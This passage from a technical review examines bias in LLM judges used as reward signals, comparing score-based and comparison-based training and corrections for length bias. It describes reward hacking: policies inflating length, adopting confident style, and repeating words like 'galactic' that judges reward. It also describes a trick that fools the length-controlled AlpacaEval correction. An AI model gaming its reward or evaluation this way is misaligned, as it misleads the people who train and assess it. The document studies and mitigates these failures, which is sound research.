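A better benchmark result shows robustness only if the evaluator doesn't share the training judge's bias. RankBuffer used one model as both the training judge and the evaluator on all four benchmarks. If that model's judgments are biased toward a confident tone, a policy that learns the tone does well in both training and evaluation.

The score-based runs also used the same model as judge and evaluator, so this overlap doesn't automatically favour comparisons. But comparing answers may make a judge more sensitive to style, as it did in tests by Tripathi and colleagues. Training on comparisons would then teach the policy more of the style the judge prefers, and the evaluator would reward it. RankBuffer's lead over DAPO, the best score-based run, was 8.6 points on AlpacaEval 2 but averaged only 2.2 on the other three benchmarks. The evaluation can't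 show how much of either lead comes from style, and the paper reports neither answer lengths nor human ratings.

Yang and colleagues also evaluated their research reports with the training judge, but then re-evaluated the models from the first pass with Qwen3-30B-A3B. The ranking changed considerably under the new judge. Training on one score per criterion fell from the best score-based method, at 42.79, to last among the trained models, at 24.22. GDPO became the best score-based run at 33.53, and all pairs reached 35.50. The tournaments in this test put four answers in each match, and the version with four repeats did best, at 43.06. Under the training judge, that version had scored 49.90 and all pairs 46.25.

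All four tournament versions did better than every other method in this test, so their lead does not depend entirely on the training judge. But the training judge and the new judge are both Qwen models, and both may favor long or confident reports. Yang and colleagues also had the new judge repeat its evaluation three times, and the averages hardly changed. The judge therefore grades the same models consistently, but we can't tell from this whether a second training run would have produced equally good models.

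The differences were much smaller on HealthBench-Professional, a medical benchmark. The best score-based run reached 50.55, while comparing all pairs reached 51.69 and the tournaments reached between 51.05 and 52.54. The comparison-based runs still scored higher, but by no more than two points.

The result was clearer with a different training judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B. The four tournament runs finished with scores between 49.28 and 55.75, while GRPO reached 47.65 with one score per criterion and 38.95 with an overall score. Tournaments also scored higher with a smaller policy of 3 billion parameters. These tests did not include GDPO or all-pairs comparison, the two strongest alternatives after the second pass.

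ArenaRL's win rates average the verdicts of two models, Qwen3-Max and Claude-4-Sonnet, and only Qwen3-Max was also the judge in training. Zhang and colleagues found that these automatic evaluations agreed with human ones 73.9% of the time, and conclude that the gains do not simply reflect the training judge's preferences. The overall rate can't settle this, because it could be the same even if people disagreed with the judges mainly where the judges had preferred ArenaRL's answers.

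Zhang and colleagues also suggest that length bias contributed to the weak results of score-based training. The fall in finished research reports, from 32 to 17, would fit a policy that had learned to write or search at greater length. But their scoring judge was given only final answers, so it could not penalize wasteful steps as the comparing judge could. The difference may therefore come from what each judge was given.

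RRC has a better safeguard against length bias, because its AlpacaEval 2 win rates include a correction for length. It also used GPT-5 to evaluate the answers, while the training judges were Llama models. Models trained on comparisons also led on WildBench, where the evaluator scores each answer separately, so their lead doesn't depend on the evaluator using the same format as the training judge. A preference for confident or well-formatted answers, shared by the evaluator and the training judges, could still contribute to the lead.

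Results on tests with known answers don't depend on an evaluator's preferences. On MATH-500, the RRC runs without voting reached 46.4 and 47.8, compared with 42.0 for the scoring reward model. On MMLU-Redux, training on scores lowered the result from 55.4 to 52.7, while training on comparisons left it almost unchanged. In the test with equal numbers of calls, though, repeated comparisons with one opponent reached 45.2 on MATH-500, close to the 45.6 and 46.4 of the two methods with several opponents.

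Jia and colleagues also report accuracy, which doesn't depend on a judge's opinion of the reasoning. It was 53.8% with separate scores and 55.9% with ranking, a difference of about 52 correct answers out of 2,500. Both results suggest that training on comparisons can produce real improvement. But the policy may also have learned to write in a style the judge likes, because a model can become more accurate and more verbose at once.

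The translation study gives the most direct evidence about a judge's systematic error. A judge that scored one translation at a time led the policy to answer in English regardless of the language the prompt asked for. GRRM started from the same 7-billion-parameter model and was trained on the same Chinese and English texts, but it read the candidates together. The table gives scores from a separate judge, gpt-oss-120b.

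| Reward | English into seven languages | Chinese into English |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 65.71 | 85.50 |
| Judge that scores one translation | 8.15 | 89.01 |
| Reward model trained on pairs | 64.93 | 88.86 |
| CometKiwi | 75.40 | 88.78 |
| BLEURT | 82.00 | 88.21 |
| GRRM | 83.86 | 89.85 |

When English was the correct output, the policy trained with GRRM scored less than a point higher than the one trained with the scoring judge. Almost all of its advantage came from not switching to English when another language was required. BLEURT scores, which are calculated using human translations, confirm this. On translations into the seven languages, the GRRM policy scored 64.65 and the scoring-judge policy scored 27.53.

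Yang and colleagues argue that a plausible but wrong translation is easier to spot next to a good one. If so, the protection depends on the group containing a good translation. Once a policy answers in English every time, the judge has no correct translation to compare with, so it has to catch the error before then.

However, CometKiwi and BLEURT also score translations one at a time, and neither led to a collapse. The two judges trained for the study also learned from different labels, because Gemini-2.5-Pro, which supplied the labels, scored the translations separately for one judge and together for the other. GRRM resisted an error that a similar scoring judge did not, but this may be partly because its labels were better.

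The reward model trained on pairs shows that judge tests can understate how much a reward model's errors matter once a policy can learn to exploit them. It learned from comparisons but scores translations separately, and it ordered pairs almost as accurately as GRRM on average (62.1% against 64.4%). Yet the policy trained with it became slightly worse at translating into the seven languages and much worse on difficult translations into Chinese, where the policy's score fell from 74.30 to 66.91.

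A judge can easily recognize an answer in the wrong language when the other candidates are in the right one. Differences in length and confidence are harder to handle, because a judge comparing two answers may notice them and reward the longer or more confident answer. To test this directly, researchers could give a judge a known preference for length, train one policy on its scores and another on its comparisons, and track the length and quality of both policies' answers. The studies of the two formats described here used judges without a deliberately added bias, so they don't show which policy would drift further.

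## What removes the bias that relative judgment leaves behind?

To remove a feature bias, a developer needs information from outside the group's scores, because those scores don't show whether a long answer scored well because of its length or its quality. The developer can measure the bias separately, penalize the feature, or train a better judge. All three have reduced bias in experiments, but each can overcorrect, teaching the policy to avoid a feature even when it improves the answer.

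### Estimating the length bonus

One correction is to estimate how many points the judge awards for length and subtract them. Linear regression makes this estimate by fitting a straight line to a group's scores plotted against answer length. Each answer's residual, its distance above or below the line, then replaces its score.

In the earlier four-answer example, the judge adds 0.5 points per hundred words, which puts the worst answer first. The regression estimates this bonus at only 0.12 points per hundred words.

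| Answer | Quality | Length (hundreds of words) | Score | Residual after regression | Score minus 0.5 per hundred words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 7.5 | +0.55 | 7 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 7.0 | −0.07 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 6.5 | −0.69 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 8.0 | +0.21 | 4 |

The best answer regains first place, but the worst still ranks second. The estimate is too low because the longer answers in this group are also worse. In general, the regression finds

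$$\hat\lambda = \lambda + \frac{\text{cov}(q, f)}{\text{var}(f)}$$

where the second term is the slope of quality against length. Here that slope is −0.38, and 0.5 − 0.38 = 0.12. If the longer answers had been better, the estimate would have been too high.

The residuals don't depend on $\lambda$. The regression therefore removes the judge's length bias completely, but it also removes any real difference in quality that correlates with length. With an unbiased judge, it would turn the correct order of 1, 2, 3, 4 into 1, 4, 2, 3. In a group of two answers of different lengths, the line passes through both points, so both residuals are zero and the policy learns nothing.

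A better way to find $\lambda$ is to have the judge score an answer and a padded copy with the same content. If 200 extra words raise the score by one point, $\lambda$ is 0.5 points per hundred words, and subtracting that bonus restores the true order, as the last column shows. The estimate doesn't have to be exact, since any correction above 0.3 gives the right order in this group. If the longest answer were the best and the shortest the worst, any correction below 0.7 would give the right order. The estimate can still be off, because padding can make an answer worse, which makes the measured bonus too small, and the judge may reward length more on some prompts than on others.

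### Length correction in evaluation

Regression corrections of this kind come from benchmarks. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) corrects a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo judges a model's answers to 805 instructions against a baseline model's answers. The regression predicts the verdicts from the model's overall strength, the difference in length between the answers and the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero estimates the win rate the model would have if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

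The correction was tested on models told to answer either concisely or in as much detail as possible. The win rate of one GPT-4 model ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% before the correction and from 41.9% to 51.6% after it. The correction also raised the correlation between the benchmark's ranking of models and Chatbot Arena's, which is based on human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98.

Dubois and colleagues also found a way to cheat the length correction. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, keeping only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression attributed the resulting losses to length, which raised the win rate from an actual 3.7% to a corrected 25.9%. Limiting the size of the length term reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%. Even without such tricks, *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved one model's corrected win rate between 23% and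 29% by asking it for answers of different lengths.

The attack works for the same reason the regression fails in the four-answer example, except that here the short answers are the bad ones, so the correction is too large. Dubois and colleagues suggest using their method in training, but they tested it only on finished models. A policy trained with the correction could learn to give short, poor answers because the correction raises their scores too much.

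### Penalizing length during training

A length penalty can be applied without estimating the judge's bias, but it still has to be the right size. If a fixed penalty per word is smaller than the judge's bonus per word, the policy still gains by writing more. If it is larger, the policy gains by writing less, even when the answers get worse. *DRPO* (2025) gives an example in which a length penalty changes the advantage of a correct answer from +1 to −0.17, so training would discourage that answer.

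A policy can also get around a fixed penalty. If the penalty starts at 500 words, the policy can write 499 words for every prompt or switch to another feature the judge rewards, such as bold headings.

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, multiply the reward by a factor that depends on length instead of subtracting a penalty:

$$\hat R_i = R_i \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\, \ell_i / \bar\ell}$$

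Here $\ell_i$ is the answer's length, $\bar\ell$ is the group's average length and $\alpha$ is 0.33. An answer of average length keeps 75% of its reward, and one twice as long keeps 60%. Subtracting a penalty lets the policy gain by shortening a worthless answer, but multiplying prevents this because a reward of zero stays zero. In their tests, subtracting a penalty quickly made answers shorter and lowered the task reward at every penalty weight they tried.

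A reward model served as the judge while Qwen3-8B was trained on general requests. The reward came from the difference between the answer's score and a reference answer's score, and GRPO then normalized the reward within each group of answers.

| Training | Arena-Hard score | Tokens per answer | AlpacaEval score | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
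| GRPO with length factor | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

With ordinary GRPO, answers doubled in length, even though the rewards were relative to both a reference answer and the group. The length factor prevented this. Some of the added length under GRPO may have been useful detail, but the shorter answers scored at least as well.

In the four-answer example, the length factor gives rewards of 6.85, 5.89, 5.07 and 4.56, in the right order. However, multiplying by the factor makes the judge's shared offset matter again. If a harsher judge scored every answer six points lower, the rewards would be 1.37, 0.84, 0.39 and 1.14, and the worst answer would rank second. The factor also penalizes length even when the judge has no length bias. In a group with the same lengths as in the example, an 800-word answer that deserves a 7 would get 3.99, while a 300-word answer that deserves a 6 would get 4.68.

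### Normalizing the penalty separately

When a developer adds a penalty to a judge's score, the component with the higher variance can dominate the sum and therefore the advantage, as *Decomposer* (2026) explains. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, normalize each component within the group before adding them:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\, \frac{r_{k,i} - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}$$

where $r_{k,i}$ is answer $i$'s reward on component $k$ and $w_k$ is that component's weight. The algorithm then rescales the totals across the whole batch.

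Suppose a developer penalizes the four answers by only 0.01 points per hundred words. The table compares the two methods with equal weights, before GDPO's final rescaling.

| Answer | Score alone | Penalty alone | GRPO on the sum | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.45 | +0.93 | +0.51 | +1.38 |
| 2 | −0.45 | +0.56 | −0.43 | +0.11 |
| 3 | −1.34 | +0.19 | −1.37 | −1.16 |
| 4 | +1.34 | −1.67 | +1.30 | −0.33 |

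Under GRPO, the penalty is too small to move the worst answer out of first place. GDPO gives the penalty as much weight as the score, which puts the best answer first and drops the worst to third. Raising the penalty's weight to 1.5 would put all the answers in the correct order.

The same step can inflate a trivial difference. Suppose the four answers have 300, 301, 302 and 303 words, and their quality scores are 4, 5, 6 and 7. The scores give them advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, and the length penalty gives them the opposite values. Each answer's total is therefore zero, so three extra words cancel three points of quality. Rescaling the batch can't restore the difference, because multiplying these totals by any factor still gives zero.

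*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) relies on the small constant in the denominator to control components that barely vary, but here a constant of $10^{-6}$ is only about 1% of the penalty's standard deviation.

Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on mathematics, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 29.4% accuracy when trained with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO. Its answers exceeded the token limit 6.5% of the time with GDPO and 10.8% with GRPO.

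With both methods, however, the policy first maximized the length reward, which was easier to earn, and its accuracy fell early in training. Halving the weight of the length reward barely changed how often answers exceeded the limit. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With GDPO, this raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of answers over the limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%.

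*What Broke & Why* (2026) also recommends making secondary rewards depend on correctness. None of the four GDPO variants in its logs beat a baseline that did this. The explanation given in the logs is that separate normalization diluted the reward for correct answers. But one run ran out of memory and another crashed or became unstable, so the logs are weak evidence against GDPO. On open-ended tasks, a developer could make secondary rewards depend on a minimum score from the judge instead, but then long answers might pass because of the judge's length bias.

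Normalizing each component separately doesn't remove bias within a component. If a judge scores accuracy, clarity and depth separately and favours long answers on all three, the bias enters the total three times.

### Penalties that change with the policy

Length is easy to measure, but a policy may exploit features that nobody thought to check. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, look for such features while training is under way. Every five steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 of the policy's recent answers with their scores. It looks for suspicious patterns in answers with positive advantages and writes at most one new penalty. A smaller judge then checks every answer against the current list, and each match costs half a point:

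$$r = r_{\text{reward model}} - 0.5 \times \text{number of penalties triggered}$$

A penalty leaves the list when none of the sampled answers triggers it any longer.

A Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters was trained on clinical counselling and creative writing, using a reward model for each task and subtracting the group average. The table gives the best and last checkpoints' scores on separate benchmarks.

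| Task | Reward model only: best | Reward model only: last | With evolving penalties: best | With evolving penalties: last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | 3.69 | 3.37 | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Creative writing | 58.9 | 54.8 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Without penalties, the reward model's scores kept rising while the benchmark results fell. About 60% of the counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost all the stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. With penalties, "Okay" spread the same way until a penalty covered it, then declined.

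GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties and also graded the counselling benchmark, so it could have favoured policies that followed its own advice. But the advantage was just as clear when another model, Kimi-K3, graded it, with final scores of 4.06 and 3.54.

New penalties make sidestepping harder, but they are always added after the policy has started to exploit a feature. This delay matters because a penalty that applies to every answer in a group cancels out, like any other shared offset. If 98% of stories contain "galactic", about 72% of 16-story groups will have it in every story, and a penalty on the word would have no effect in those groups. The method also depends on GLM 5.2 to recognize what is undesirable. A penalty on "Okay" applies to harmless occasional uses as well as habitual ones.

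### Training the judge on biased examples

Developers can also try to remove the bias from the judge itself. Separate analyses before a comparison and swapped answer orders, both described earlier, change how a developer uses a judge. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, retrain it. They first built JudgeBiasBench, a test with 12 types of bias:

- Seven concern the answer's style: length, citations of authority, attractive formatting, assertiveness, flattery or agreement with the user, emotional tone and specific-sounding details.
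- Two concern the surrounding text, such as a claim that most people prefer one answer.
- The other three are position, gender and race.

For the style biases, a language model rewrote each pair of answers to add the feature to the worse one and weaken it in the better one. The main measure is the share of correct verdicts that become wrong after such a change. Among 18 judges, this share ranged from 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 42.4% for Prometheus-7B-V2.0, a model trained specifically to judge.

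A low rate on this test doesn't make a judge safe for training. The reward model that Li and colleagues used, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, had one of the lowest rates, at 11.4%, yet training with it using ordinary GRPO doubled the length of answers.

To train more robust judges, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o write additional losing answers that contained subtle errors but strongly displayed one of the features that bias judges. They rewarded correct choices when training judges that write out a verdict, and they trained reward models to score the good answer above both the ordinary losing answer and the biased one.

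| Judge | Training | Accuracy on original pairs | Accuracy on biased pairs | Correct verdicts that became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, written verdicts | Ordinary | 73.1% | 64.9% | 20.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, written verdicts | With biased examples | 72.1% | 77.4% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reward model | Ordinary | 77.0% | 56.9% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reward model | With biased examples | 75.5% | 80.5% | 12.2% |
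| Llama-3.1-8B, reward model | Ordinary | 79.8% | 60.0% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward model | With biased examples | 77.2% | 83.7% | 9.3% |

The retrained judges made far fewer of these errors, but they were also more accurate on the biased pairs than on the original ones. A judge that ignored the features should do about equally well on both. The retrained judges may instead have learned to treat a confident tone or attractive formatting as a sign of a bad answer. This would help them on the test, because for most bias types the worse answer always has the feature. A policy trained with such a judge could learn to hedge and avoid useful formatting. Testing the judges on pairs where the better answer has the feature would show whether they overcorrect.

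Too many biased examples also make a judge worse at ordinary judging. With one biased pair for every four ordinary pairs, the judge that writes verdicts scored 60.7% on RMB, a general test of judges, compared with 61.6% without biased examples. With equal numbers of both, it scored 53.2%, and its error rate on the biased pairs was no lower.

Retraining a reward model against known biases may also leave others that the policy can exploit. Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 pairs to their counselling reward model's training data, each contrasting a good reply with one that triggered a penalty. A policy trained on the new reward model still eventually got worse benchmark results as its reward rose, and it exploited mostly different features than before.

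### Stating what should count

Preferences alone don't show why people chose one answer over another, so a judge trained only on them can easily learn to favor length. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter judge to follow a principle written in plain language. The judge takes the principle, the prompt and a group of answers, reasons about them, and then scores and ranks all the answers.

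They tested it on RM-Bench, whose hard pairs each contain a correct, concise answer and a wrong one with more detail and formatting. They gave all the judges the principle of putting factual accuracy before presentation and length.

| Judge | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 89.3% | 52.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.7% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.4% | 74.4% |
| RewardAnything-8B | 89.4% | 84.4% |

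RewardAnything started from Qwen3-8B and gained 10 points on the hard pairs. The conventional reward model at the top of the table did as well on easy pairs but was barely better than chance on hard ones. GPT-4.1 also lost 16 points, even with the principle in its prompt. Tripathi and colleagues also found that telling judges to ignore length was not enough. These results suggest that judges need training to follow such instructions reliably.

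Removing the principles from both training and use lowered accuracy from 81.9% to 67.4% on the benchmark that Yu and colleagues built. Each principle in that benchmark defines which answer is correct, so a judge that can't see the principle has to guess. The drop therefore doesn't show how much principles reduce bias.

A principle also covers only what its author thought of. If it warns against length and formatting, a policy can still exploit an authoritative tone. Yu and colleagues trained a policy with their judge, using GRPO, 2,000 prompts and a principle about handling unsafe requests. The policy wrongly refused slightly fewer safe requests than one trained with a conventional reward model, and GPT-4.1 preferred its answers overall. The comparison did not measure length bias, so it doesn't show whether the judge still resists long, wrong answers when a policy is trained against it.
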